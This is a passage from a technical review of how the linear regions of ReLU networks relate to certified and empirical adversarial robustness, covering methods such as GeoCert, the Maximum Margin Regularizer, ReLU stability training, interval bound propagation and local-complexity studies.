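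The distance to the nearest item on the list is always a valid certificate, so the search is useful even if it stops early. Starting from (0.2, 1.5) in the triangle with the constant −13, GeoCert first takes the left wall, at distance 0.2, and crosses it. The decision boundary in the new region is at least 0.54 away. The next item is the piece of the decision boundary inside the triangle, at distance 0.5, so the search ends after two regions and correctly returns 0.5.

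In the neighbouring regions, GeoCert has to measure the distance to each wall or piece of decision boundary, not just to the hyperplane that contains it. In the triangle example, the decision boundary beyond the left wall lies on a line that would pass only 0.03 from the data point if extended into the triangle. That line isn't part of the decision boundary inside the triangle, so 0.03 would be a needlessly low bound. Finding the distance to the piece itself requires solving a linear program for ℓ∞ or a quadratic program for ℓ2.

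The algorithm also relies on linear regions meeting along shared faces. Jordan and colleagues prove that they always do, so the boundary of a union of linear regions has no more flat pieces than the regions have walls in total. They also show that the boundary of a union of arbitrary polytopes can have exponentially many flat pieces.

GeoCert must examine every region that the final ball touches, so small regions make the exact answer much harder to compute. Xu and colleagues similarly visit every region in a bounded area, and their method's running time depends on how many of the neurons' hyperplanes pass through that area. In an example with two inputs, 20 neurons cut a square into 91 regions. In a network with thousands of neurons, the nearest region edge may be less than 0.001 from the data point and the decision boundary about 1 away, so there are probably far too many regions in between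 to search.

GeoCert can shorten its search by running an attack. The distance to any adversarial example the attack finds is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one, so GeoCert can ignore walls farther away than that. It can also use a limit on how fast the score lead can shrink to decide which directions to search first. If the lead is still large at a wall, the decision boundary must be well beyond it, so GeoCert can postpone searching in that direction.

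The experiments used very small networks. Two of them, with 70 and 40 hidden neurons, distinguished ones from sevens on MNIST. The table gives averages over 128 images, with distances in ℓ2. Mixed-integer programming, the other exact method, represents each neuron's on/off state with a binary variable. Fast-Lip computes a lower bound from limits on how fast the scores can change.

| Method | Distance, 70 neurons | Seconds | Distance, 40 neurons | Seconds |
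|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lip | 1.289 | 0.01 | 1.319 | 0.01 |
| GeoCert | 1.555 | 4.8 | 1.607 | 21.9 |
| Mixed-integer programming | 1.555 | 4.0 | 1.607 | 5.8 |

Fast-Lip certified more than 80% of the exact distance in about a hundredth of a second, without searching region by region. So a good certificate doesn't always require large regions or a search through small ones.

On a network with 60 hidden neurons, neither of the two exact methods, GeoCert and mixed-integer programming, finished within five minutes. GeoCert's lower bounds for five images ranged from 1.36 to 2.50, compared with 1.0 or 2.0 from mixed-integer programming. But Jordan and colleagues ran mixed-integer programming only at perturbation sizes that doubled each time, such as 1, 2 and 4, so it could not have proved a bound of 2.5.

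*Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (2020) addresses the easier problem of deciding whether any perturbation up to a chosen size changes the prediction. The algorithm examines the activation regions around the input and either proves that no such perturbation exists, finds an adversarial example, or returns "unknown".

### When robustness requires many regions

Some classification problems can't be solved robustly with only a few regions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, start with two classes that lie on concentric circles. A ReLU network's decision boundary consists of straight segments, with at most one in each linear region. If the circles have radii r₁ and r₂, and the network must resist every perturbation up to ε, the segments have to fit in the gap between radius r₁ + ε and radius r₂ − ε. That takes at least

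π / arccos((r₁ + ε) / (r₂ − ε))

segments. For radii of 1 and 3, three segments are enough to separate the circles, but resisting perturbations of 0.9 takes at least 8, and perturbations of 0.99 at least 23. No network can resist perturbations larger than 1, because the circles are only 2 apart.

In higher dimensions, the number grows much faster. Let R be the radius of the sphere halfway between two concentric spheres in d dimensions. A decision boundary on that sphere would be the most robust possible. If the network's robustness is within τ of that maximum, its decision boundary stays within τ of the halfway sphere. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's theorem says that the number of linear regions N is then at least

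2√π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / Γ(d/2) · (R / 4τ)^((d − 1)/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The first part grows only like the square root of d, so the bound is exponential in d when τ is less than a quarter of R.

The proof compares areas. The decision boundary has to enclose the inner sphere of a thin shell, so its total area is at least that sphere's area. Each flat piece has to fit inside the shell, so it can't extend more than √(4τR) from its centre. Dividing the total area by the largest possible area of one piece gives the bound. (The published proof uses R as the radius of the shell's inner sphere, which should be R − τ. Comparing the angles that the pieces cover, as in the circle example, avoids this problem and gives an even larger minimum in the examples below.)

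In nine dimensions, a cube with 18 faces fits between spheres of radius 1 and 3. It separates the two classes, but it has no robustness because it touches both spheres. A classifier needs more than 4,500 regions to resist perturbations of 0.9.

The theorem limits the size of each flat piece of the decision boundary, not the inradius of the region that contains it. A simple volume argument, which isn't in the paper, connects the two. The inspheres of different regions can't overlap, so only a limited number of large ones fit inside the outer sphere. In 784 dimensions, with the same radii, resisting perturbations of 0.9999 requires at least 10¹⁴⁴⁹ regions, but fewer than 10¹³⁹⁵ balls of radius 0.05 could fit. Almost all regions must therefore have inradii below 0.05 within the outer sphere. For perturbations of 0.9, the same argument gives only a weak bound of about 1.4 on most inradii.

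Near-perfect robustness in this problem therefore requires small regions, the opposite of what the conjecture suggests. Real images don't lie on concentric spheres, but any problem with a curved gap between its classes could have a similar requirement. The regions counted in the theorem lie along the decision boundary, which is far from the data in a robust network. The data points could still lie in large regions, so the conjecture might hold for manifold regions and fail for decision regions.

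## Does training for larger regions make a network more robust?

Training a network so that the edges of its linear regions lie farther from its data makes its robustness much easier to prove, but it is less clear whether this makes the network harder to attack. The training methods that enlarge regions usually change other things too, and in experiments that separate these effects, resistance to attack does not improve consistently.

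### The Maximum Margin Regularizer

Croce and colleagues turned the two distances in the previous section's theorem, d_B and d_D, into a training penalty called the Maximum Margin Regularizer (MMR). For a training image x, the penalty is

MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − d_B(x)/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D(x)/γ_D),

where γ_B and γ_D are target distances chosen in advance. The distance d_D is calculated as before, but for the image's correct class rather than the predicted one, so it is negative if the network misclassifies the image.

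The region term (the part with d_B) shrinks as the nearest edge moves away and is zero once the edge is at least the target distance γ_B from the image. The margin term (the part with d_D) does the same for the decision boundary. At the point (0.2, 1.5) in the 3-4-5 triangle with the constant −13, d_B is 0.2 and d_D is 0.5. If both targets are 0.4 and the point is correctly classified, the region term is 1 − 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and the margin term is zero. If the point belonged to the other class, d_D would be −0.5 and the margin term would be 2.25.

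Moving only the nearest wall at each training step is slow, and another wall may be almost as close. In practice, Croce and colleagues therefore average the region term over the k_B nearest hyperplanes:

(1/k_B) · the sum over i = 1, …, k_B of max(0, 1 − d_B^i(x)/γ_B),

where d_B^i(x) is the distance to the i-th nearest. With k_B = 2, the triangle's region term is 0.25, because the second wall is 1.08 away and adds nothing. They average the margin term over several classes in the same way. During training, k_B falls from 10% to 2% of the number of hidden neurons, so that the penalty gradually concentrates on the nearest walls.

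The network is then trained to minimize the average, over all training images, of

cross-entropy(x) + λ · MMR(x).

Cross-entropy is the usual measure of classification error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best values of γ_B and γ_D were equal, usually 1.5 to 2 times the size of the perturbations the network was meant to resist.

MMR increases the boundary distance, not the inradius, although the paper's title refers to the "maximization of linear regions". Croce and colleagues didn't compute the inradius. The increase in boundary distance is large. In an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, the theorem's certificates averaged 0.22 after training with MMR, so the average boundary distance was at least that. Hanin and Rolnick's measurements suggest that it is at most about 0.0015 in a normally trained network of this size.

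### What the region term adds

To isolate the effect of region size, Croce and colleagues trained some networks with the full penalty and others with only the margin term. The table gives average perturbation sizes in ℓ2 over 1,000 test images. The certified size, from the convex certification method, is a lower bound on the minimal perturbation, and the size found by the Carlini–Wagner attack is an upper bound. Each arrow shows the change from the margin term alone to the full penalty.

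| Data and hidden layers | Certified size | Size found by attack | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 0.35 → 0.69 | 1.69 → 1.69 | 0.93% → 1.51% |
| MNIST, 10 | 0.20 → 0.48 | 1.62 → 1.48 | 1.21% → 1.87% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 0.31 → 0.50 | 1.30 → 0.85 | 9.83% → 10.22% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 | 0.13 → 0.68 | 1.15 → 1.18 | 10.32% → 11.73% |
| Traffic signs, 1 | 0.48 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.69 | 12.09% → 11.15% |
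| Traffic signs, 10 | 0.12 → 0.64 | 0.48 → 0.67 | 12.41% → 12.82% |

The region term raised the certified size in every comparison, by a factor of 1.4 to 5.3. The size found by the attack rose in three comparisons, fell in two and stayed the same in one. If attackers could succeed with small perturbations because the regions were small, enlarging the regions should have raised the attack sizes much more consistently.

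The region term did make the traffic-sign networks more robust on average. Their certified sizes with the term (0.69 and 0.64) are larger than their attack sizes without it (0.63 and 0.48). In the other four comparisons, the ranges between the certified and attack sizes overlap, so average robustness could have increased or decreased.

The difference may arise because the region term makes the margin term more accurate. The margin term pushes away the decision boundary of the local affine function, which is the network's real decision boundary only if it lies inside the region. After training with the full penalty, the theorem gave the exact minimal perturbation for at least 94% of test images in the traffic-sign networks, so the margin term was acting on the real decision boundary in nearly every case. The share was 10% to 11% on Fashion-MNIST and at most 0.2% on MNIST. If this explanation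 is right, large regions help because they make the margin term more likely to act on the real decision boundary, and small regions are not necessarily a weakness in themselves.

### Resistance to attack and provable robustness

Croce and colleagues also compared MMR with other training methods. The table shows results for the MNIST network with one hidden layer under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1. Robust error is the share of images that the network misclassifies after some permitted perturbation. Attacks give a lower bound on it, and certification gives an upper bound.

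| Training | Ordinary error | Robust error, at least | Robust error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.44% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 0.92% | 10.0% | 99.0% |
| MMR | 2.11% | 22.5% | 24.9% |
| MMR and adversarial training | 2.04% | 14.0% | 14.1% |
| Training with the convex method | 3.19% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

MMR made the network more robust than plain training did, since robust error was at most 24.9% with MMR and at least 93.0% with plain training. But MMR also includes a margin term, so this comparison doesn't show what the larger regions contributed.

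MMR gave better provable guarantees than adversarial training but was less resistant to attack. Attacks succeeded on more than twice as many images against the MMR network as against the adversarially trained one. The MMR network's true robust error is known to within 2.4 percentage points, while the adversarially trained network's could be anywhere from 10.0% to 99.0%. Combining the two methods narrowed the range to 0.1 points and made the network provably more robust than MMR alone did.

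In 12 of the 14 comparisons across all the datasets, networks and norms tested, combining MMR with adversarial training gave an upper bound on robust error below the plain network's lower bound. The other two comparisons used convolutional networks attacked in ℓ2, where networks trained with MMR alone did worse under attack than plain ones. Their robust error was at least 5.8% on MNIST, compared with 3.1%, and at least 50.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.2%. This was partly because MMR had raised ordinary error, from 0.85% to 2.57% on MNIST and from 23.31% to 40.92% on CIFAR-10.

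A region term isn't necessary for good certificates either. Training with the convex method, which minimizes the worst error that its bounds allow, gave the lowest certified error in the table. Cross-Lipschitz regularization only penalizes differences between the gradients of the class scores, so it makes the network flatter without directly moving region boundaries. For ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST, it gave a robust error between 2.5% and 7.2%, compared with 5.9% to 8.8% for MMR alone.

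Larger regions also make exact verification much faster. Mixed-integer programming is slow mainly because of neurons that might switch on or off within the permitted perturbation, and there are fewer of these when the region's boundaries are farther from the image. Croce and colleagues ran the method on convolutional networks for 1,000 MNIST images, with a limit of two minutes per image. On the plain network, it took almost 2,000 minutes because nearly every image reached the time limit, and it certified almost none of them. On the networks trained with MMR, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and determined whether the network was robust for at least 99.3% of the images.

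### Fewer neurons that switch

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) targeted the switching neurons directly in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. They call a neuron stable at an image if it stays on, or stays off, for every permitted perturbation. If all neurons are stable, all permitted perturbed versions of the image lie inside one linear region.

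Their penalty uses a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's pre-activation over all permitted perturbations. They compute the bounds with interval arithmetic, which carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. For each neuron, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + l·u).

If l and u have the same sign, the neuron can't switch and the penalty is close to −1. For example, l = 1 and u = 2 give −0.995. If they have opposite signs, as with l = −3 and u = 2, the penalty rises towards 1. The computed ranges are sometimes wider than the true ones, so the penalty affects every unstable neuron but also some that are already stable.

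The table shows how the number of unstable neurons changed as Xiao and colleagues added one method after another to adversarial training. The network is convolutional, with roughly 4,800 neurons, and the perturbations to MNIST images are at most 0.1 in ℓ∞ norm. Provable accuracy is the share of images that mixed-integer programming could prove robust within two minutes. Verification was so slow for the network trained with adversarial training alone that they used only 100 images and allowed an hour for each.

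| Training | Unstable neurons | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Provable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 1,517.9 | 99.17% | 95.04% | 19.00% |
| + penalty on the sizes of weights | 505.3 | 99.00% | 95.25% | 82.17% |
| + removal of very small weights | 502.7 | 98.99% | 95.38% | 89.13% |
| + removal of neurons that rarely switch | 278.2 | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% |
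| + stability penalty | 101.0 | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% |

From the first row to the last, the number of unstable neurons fell by a factor of 15 and provable accuracy rose from 19% to 94%, while accuracy under PGD varied by no more than 0.4 percentage points. This is strong evidence that, in networks that are already adversarially trained, the number of region boundaries near an image greatly affects how often robustness can be proved but has very little effect on how often attacks succeed.

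PGD can miss adversarial examples, but the exact verifier gives a similar result for the last step, adding the stability penalty. It puts the true robust accuracy between 91.58% and 94.45% without the penalty, and between 94.33% and 94.38% with it. So the penalty either lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.12 percentage points or raised it by at most 2.80.

Even with the stability penalty, the average image has about 100 neurons that can switch within the permitted perturbations. The nearest edge of a typical image's region is therefore still less than 0.1 away in ℓ∞. Fewer boundaries pass near the image than without the penalty, and mixed-integer programming works even though the region doesn't contain all the permitted perturbations.

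On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the stability penalty removed boundaries, cutting the number of unstable neurons from 665.9 to 54.2, and raised provable accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27%. But ordinary accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%, and accuracy under PGD fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons, which would be consistent with Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's result that some problems can't be solved robustly with few regions.

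### Larger regions for stable gradients

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, enlarged regions for a different purpose, to make explanations of a network's predictions more stable. Researchers often explain a prediction by its gradient, which shows how much each pixel affects the output. If the regions are tiny, an imperceptible change to the image can completely change the gradient, and therefore the explanation.

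They started from the same boundary distance as Croce and colleagues, |h_i(x)| / ‖∇h_i(x)‖ for the nearest neuron. Maximizing this ratio directly makes training difficult, so they replaced it with a smoother penalty, averaged over many or all of the neurons:

‖∇h_i(x)‖² + C · max(0, 1 − |h_i(x)|).

The second part penalizes pre-activations below 1 in absolute value, and C sets the strength of that penalty. The first part makes it harder to avoid the penalty simply by scaling up the network's weights.

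The table shows the results for a fully connected network on the 10,000 MNIST test images.

| Training | Accuracy | Median boundary distance (ℓ2) | Regions containing test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98% | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| Moderate penalty | 98% | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
| Strong penalty | 97% | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

The median boundary distance is 15 times as large with the moderate penalty and about 50 times as large with the strong one. Lee and colleagues describe the gains as about 10 and 30 times, which fits their ℓ1 norm figures better. The plain network's median, a direct measurement, is close to the range that Hanin and Rolnick's results suggest for networks with a few thousand neurons.

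With the strong penalty, some regions are large enough to contain several test images, including similar-looking digits of different classes, such as a one and a seven. If the network classifies both correctly, its decision boundary must pass between them inside the region. Yet a median of 0.03 is small compared with the perturbations of around 1 that change the predictions of ordinary MNIST networks.

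Lee and colleagues stress that a stable gradient isn't the same as adversarial robustness, because a gradient can be both stable and large. They ran no standard adversarial attacks. In the closest experiment, which used a ResNet on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, they searched for perturbations of up to 8/256 in ℓ∞ that changed the gradient as much as possible. These perturbations also changed the predicted class for 40 of 1,024 images with the penalty and 42 without it. This is little evidence about robustness, because the search wasn't designed to change the class and the penalty lowered the median change in gradient by only 6%.

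### Does adversarial training enlarge regions?

Adversarial training seems to enlarge the linear regions around the data, although its objective doesn't include them. The most direct evidence is in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019), which adds random noise to CIFAR-10 test images and measures the share of neurons in convolutional networks that keep their on/off state. As the noise grew, more neurons kept their state in the adversarially trained network than in the normally trained one. Adversarial training made no difference around random inputs that look nothing like photographs.

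The paper interprets this as an increase in region size, but the shared neuron states don't measure the distance to the region's boundary. An image leaves its region as soon as one neuron switches, so even if 99% of neurons keep their state, the noisy image may be many regions away. The results appear only as curves, which makes the size of the effect hard to judge.

All of these networks used batch normalization, so adversarial training may also have moved the boundaries away from the data in Benz and colleagues' normalized networks. The paper includes no networks without batch normalization, so it can't show whether this explains their results.

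The same experiments suggest that larger regions may be a by-product of a flatter network. A second training method penalized the largest factor by which the network can stretch a small perturbation of a training image. It made networks about as robust as adversarial training did, and it also enlarged their regions. The paper proves that the two methods are equivalent under certain conditions, including that the permitted perturbations all lie within a single linear region. Since both methods make the network flatter and enlarge its regions, the added robustness could come from either change.

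Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured linear regions along straight lines near test images, where they could find every boundary crossing exactly. Adversarially trained networks had fewer regions along these lines than ordinary ones. DiffAI, which trains a network on computed bounds for whole sets of perturbed inputs, gave the largest reduction, up to a factor of five. Sotoudeh and Thakur say that having fewer regions may contribute to the networks' robustness, but they don't test this.

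Adversarial training enlarges linear regions too little, if at all, to make certification easy. In the ℓ2 experiments of Croce and colleagues, it increased the perturbation that the attack needed in all ten comparisons with plain training, by up to 0.89. Their tables show the certified size rising in seven of the ten, by at most 0.10, although they write that it almost never improved. When Xiao and colleagues used adversarial training alone, about 1,500 of the network's neurons, almost a third, were still unstable.

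### Certified training in 2026

Most of these experiments are from 2018 and 2019, and other methods have since overtaken MMR. Certified training, which aims for networks that are both accurate and provably robust, now relies largely on interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP uses the same interval arithmetic as the stability penalty, but extends it to the class scores and trains the network to be correct even for the worst scores in the range. Several newer versions combine these bounds with adversarial examples.

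*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for such methods, includes the same MNIST task with perturbations of up to 0.1 in ℓ∞. IBP and three of its successors (CROWN-IBP, SABR and TAPS) reached certified accuracies of 98.2% to 98.5%. The best certified accuracy with MMR in 2019 was 96.4%, measured on a smaller set of 1,000 images.

Adversarial training still leaves a gap between attack resistance and provability. In *CTBENCH*, a network trained with PGD kept 98.97% accuracy under attack, slightly more than networks trained with any of these four certified methods. But the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. For the network trained with IBP, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy differed by only 0.01 points.

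*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and another variant, MTL-IBP. Which method is best depends on the dataset, the perturbation size and how much ordinary accuracy one is willing to give up for certified accuracy.

Neither benchmark includes MMR, and there is little sign that anyone still trains networks with a loss term for region size. Patel and Montúfar mention a 2023 algorithm, though, that uses the structure of linear regions to improve robustness. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) cites polyhedral envelope regularization, a geometric method from 2021, but that doesn't mean the method is still in use.

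The other main approach is to build networks with a known Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change, and train them to classify with a large margin. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews ten years of this work. If the predicted class leads every other class by at least m, and that lead can shrink by at most L per unit of distance, then no perturbation smaller than m/L can change the prediction. With m = 2 and L = 1, for example, the prediction is certified against any perturbation smaller than 2, however many linear regions lie within that distance.

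## Do region size and robustness change together during training?

Region size and robustness increase together in several kinds of network, but usually only if training continues long after the network has fitted its data. Fewer region boundaries then lie near the data, and robust accuracy rises. This timing doesn't establish that larger regions cause the robustness, because a drop in the network's sensitivity to its input could produce both changes.

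### Counting boundaries around a data point

Humayun and colleagues estimate local complexity by counting the neurons that switch on or off within a small frame around a data point x. They choose P random orthogonal directions v₁, …, v_P and use the points x + r·v_p and x − r·v_p as the frame's corners. In most experiments, P is 25 and r is 0.005, so the frame has 50 corners. They run the corners through the network and count the neurons in all layers that are on at some corners and off at others, since each such neuron's boundary must pass between those corners. This count is the local complexity at x, which they average over at least 1,000 points.

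The count is approximate in deeper layers because earlier layers bend and stretch the frame. In a convolutional network, this distortion was small for radii up to 0.014. Humayun and colleagues also computed exact counts of the regions near each of 500 training images in an MNIST network, at 20 stages of training. The exact and approximate counts changed similarly during training.

The frame covers a smaller neighbourhood than its radius suggests. In 784 dimensions, a random direction runs almost parallel to any given boundary, so moving 0.005 along it typically brings the point only about 0.005/28 ≈ 0.0002 closer to that boundary. The best of 25 random directions brings it about 0.0004 closer. So the count mostly covers boundaries within about 0.0004 of the image, similar to the median distance of 0.0006 that Lee and colleagues measured in a plain MNIST network.

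By contrast, an attack that may change each pixel by 0.03 can move an MNIST image by up to 0.84 in Euclidean distance, about 2,000 times as far. The count covers only a tiny part of the space that such an attack can reach. Humayun and colleagues found similar patterns at larger radii, with some exceptions. In their shallowest MNIST network, for example, the count fell late in training only at the larger radii.

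### The late fall in boundaries

The count usually goes through three phases. It falls at the start of training, then rises around both training and test points, generally until the network classifies all its training data correctly. Much later it falls again. Humayun and colleagues call this second fall region migration, because the region boundaries move away from the data and towards the decision boundary. Networks start to resist attack during this phase without training on attacked examples, an effect termed delayed robustness in the paper.

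Humayun and colleagues found delayed robustness in fully connected networks on MNIST, convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes), and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They attacked these networks using PGD with ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.03 to 0.20, taking 100 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other datasets. They also found it in a small GPT-style language model trained on Shakespeare, where they perturbed the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the text inside the model, by 0.03. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet18, robust accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 training steps and nearly matched ordinary test accuracy after 200,000.

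PGD alone could be misleading, because the gradient of the error can almost vanish in a network that has trained for a very long time. Humayun and colleagues therefore also used AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. Accuracy under AutoAttack also rose late in training.

To see where the boundaries go, they computed every region in two-dimensional slices of an MNIST network's input space. Late in training, two slices close to the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two slices of equal area farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018. The network's robust accuracy rose and fell repeatedly, and region boundaries became more concentrated around the decision boundary at each peak. This repeated pattern is better evidence of a connection than a single coinciding change would be.

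Changes to the training setup often shift the timing of both region migration and delayed robustness. Delayed robustness appears earlier with wider or deeper networks, larger batches and more training data, which Humayun and colleagues connect to earlier region migration. Training on more images with random labels delays both. But each of these changes also affects how quickly the network learns in general, so they don't isolate the effect of the regions.

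Training usually ends well before this stage. The main MNIST experiment ran for 100,000 steps in batches of 200 images from a training set of 1,000, or 20,000 passes through the data. The second fall began after about 2,000 passes. Zhu and colleagues tracked their upper bound on the number of regions near a data point for only 20 passes, also with 1,000 images. The bound fell for the first several passes and then rose, while the average distance to the nearest boundary rose and then fell. Their abstract mentions only the first part of this pattern, in which boundaries move away from the training data.

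These results match the first two phases, as does the rise and fall in boundary distance that Hanin and Rolnick measured. Zhang and Wu used early stopping, so the inradii they measured probably come from networks that hadn't reached region migration.

### Where the count and robustness diverge

A fall in the count isn't enough to make a network robust. The count also falls at the start of training, long before the networks resist attack. In a CIFAR-10 network with batch normalization, the count rose from the start and later fell somewhat, but delayed robustness didn't appear. However, the count stayed higher than in the network without batch normalization, so it may not have fallen far enough.

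Strong weight decay lowered the peak number of boundaries near the data, but it also delayed or removed the second fall in that number, and Humayun and colleagues list it among the changes that delay robustness. A network can therefore have fewer boundaries near its data in mid-training without becoming robust sooner. The paper isn't entirely consistent on this point, since it also reports that weight decay can make region migration happen earlier, depending on the amount.

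All these comparisons use averages over many data points. Average local complexity can fall while robust accuracy rises even if, at every point in training, the images with few boundaries around them are no more robust than the others. The conjecture is about individual images, so testing it requires comparing images within the same network, which training curves don't do.

### Local complexity as a sum of gradients

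Patel and Montúfar reproduced the late fall in local complexity and the accompanying rise in robustness in a network trained on MNIST, with four layers of 200 neurons. They also developed a theory that partly explains this pattern. They define local complexity as the average density of boundaries described earlier, rather than as a count on a frame.

They show that if the random noise in the biases has standard deviation σ, local complexity is approximately

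LC ≈ the sum over hidden neurons i of the average of ‖∇h_i(x)‖ · ρ_i(x),

where ρ_i(x) = exp(−h_i(x)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)).

The average is over the data and the noise. The first factor is the length of the neuron's gradient. The second is the probability density for the noise to make the neuron's pre-activation zero at x, which would put the neuron's boundary there. The sum omits a neuron at any x where it cannot affect the output.

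At the point (0.2, 1.5) in the 3-4-5 triangle, the first neuron has a pre-activation of 0.2 and a gradient of length 1. If σ is 0.1, this neuron contributes about 0.54. The other two boundaries are too far away to contribute noticeably.

Local complexity in this sense depends on how the weights are scaled as well as on where the boundaries are. If we halve the first neuron's weights and bias and double the weight on its output, the network computes the same function and has the same regions, but the same noise shifts the neuron's boundary twice as far. The neuron's contribution rises from 0.54 to 1.21. A difference in local complexity between two networks, or between two stages of training, can therefore partly reflect weight scaling.

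Patel and Montúfar connect low local complexity to hidden representations that vary in only a few dimensions as the input changes. They also bound local complexity in terms of the size of the weights, and argue informally that weight decay should keep it low late in training. That argument gives no bound without weight decay, and most of the experiments where Humayun and colleagues found region migration used none.

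### From local complexity to sensitivity

The main result for robustness concerns total variation (TV), which Patel and Montúfar define as the average length of the gradient of the network's output, again over the data and the noise. For a network with L layers and a single output, their bound rearranges to

TV ≤ (C / (L·c)) · (LC + two correction terms).

C is the largest Lipschitz constant among the parts of the network that follow each layer. The constant c equals exp(−η² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)), where η is any positive number. One correction accounts for pre-activations more than η from zero, and the other for neurons that can't affect the output.

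The bound relies on the chain rule. The output's gradient at x can't be longer than the sum of the gradient lengths in any one layer, multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the layers after it. A network whose output is steep on average must therefore have either large hidden gradients, which raise local complexity, or very steep later layers.

If local complexity is low and C is moderate, the output can't be very steep on average. But local complexity can be high even when the output isn't steep. For example, the two extra neurons added to the triangle in an earlier section, each with an output weight of 0.001, create boundaries very close to the data point but hardly change the output's gradient. Total variation also may not fall when local complexity does, because C can grow during training. Patel and Montúfar mention this as a reason the two don't always move together in their experiments.

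With only one input dimension, low total variation can rule out adversarial examples. Suppose the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a negative score means the other class, and the network's score at some point is above 0.5. For the score to become negative anywhere between 0 and 1, it would have to change by more than 0.5, which would require an average steepness, and therefore a total variation, above 0.5.

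This argument fails for images. With 784 inputs, the score can drop steeply within a part of the neighbourhood that has almost no volume. For example, a ball half as wide as the neighbourhood fills only about one part in 10²³⁶ of it. An adversary needs just one such drop, even though it barely changes the average.

Total variation also doesn't account for how far the predicted class's score is ahead of the others. Dividing all the output layer's weights and biases by ten divides the total variation by ten, but every prediction and every minimal adversarial perturbation stays the same. The bound supports the idea that networks with fewer boundaries tend to have lower average sensitivity, but for images it gives no guarantee against the worst perturbation.

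### One cause for both changes

Large hidden gradients can both bring region boundaries closer to the data and make the output more sensitive. For a given pre-activation, a larger gradient means a closer boundary, and that gradient also contributes to the output's gradient through the chain rule.

For example, suppose a network first multiplies its single input u by a number a. The next layer's neurons switch when the product reaches 1, 2 and 3, and the predicted class changes when it reaches 2.5. For a data point at u = 0, the effect of a is:

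| Multiplier a | Boundary distance | Spacing between boundaries | Minimal adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

Reducing the multiplier a from 10 to 1 during training would both enlarge the regions and make the network more robust. Removing the neurons that switch at 1 and 3, and adjusting the rest to keep the decision boundary at 2.5, would also enlarge the regions, but the minimal perturbation would stay the same.

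Long training may have a similar effect. Patel and Montúfar draw on earlier work in which training with a little weight decay eventually moves towards a network that classifies every training example by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. Smaller weights limit the hidden gradients, and therefore local complexity. They also limit how steep the output is, so with the margin fixed, it takes a larger perturbation to change the class. The earlier work assumes smooth networks, so Patel and Montúfar use it only as a heuristic for ReLU networks.

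The size of a region also doesn't determine the network's tangent sensitivity inside it. *Tangent Space Sensitivity and Distribution of Linear Regions in ReLU Networks* (Daroczy, 2020) uses this term for how quickly the gradient of the output with respect to the weights changes as the input changes. That gradient indicates how training on an input would change the weights. In the network w₂·max(0, w₁x) with w₁ positive, the gradient is (w₂x, w₁x) for positive x, so the tangent sensitivity is (w₂, w₁). For negative x, the tangent sensitivity is zero.

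Daroczy proves that tangent sensitivity is constant within each activation region. The region's size determines how far that value applies, but not the value itself. In the small network above, changing both weights from 1 to 10 makes the tangent sensitivity ten times as large without moving the boundary at x = 0. Daroczy proposes a possible connection between the distribution of regions and adversarial robustness but doesn't test it. The experiments use tangent sensitivity to estimate a CIFAR-10 network's test loss and accuracy, without any attacks. Daroczy also points out that measures of region size such as the inradius ignore the distribution of the data, so they may describe large regions that contain no data.

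### Massive activations

Fahradyan and colleagues propose that massive activations cause region migration. These are a few entries in a network's hidden representation that are orders of magnitude larger than the others. Researchers first described them in large language models, and the group also finds them in image classifiers, including a ResNet18 and a fully connected network with residual connections. In their experiments, massive activations grow as local complexity falls and robustness rises.

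The idea is that one very large entry can decide whether a neuron is on or off, so small changes to the other entries can't switch it. Let x_k be the massive entry in the input to a layer. Suppose the other entries together have length less than η|x_k|, where η is between 0 and 1. Suppose also that every neuron's weight on the massive entry, w_ik, is larger in absolute value than η times the length of its other weights, w_i,−k. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that the representation is then more than δ from every hyperplane in the layer if

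|x_k| > (δ‖w_i‖ + |b_i|) / (|w_ik| − η‖w_i,−k‖) for every neuron i.

For example, suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.6 on the massive entry, its other weights form a vector of length 0.8, its bias is 0.5, and η is 0.5. A massive entry above 7.5 then guarantees a distance of more than 1 from the neuron's hyperplane, and one above 52.5 guarantees a distance of more than 10.

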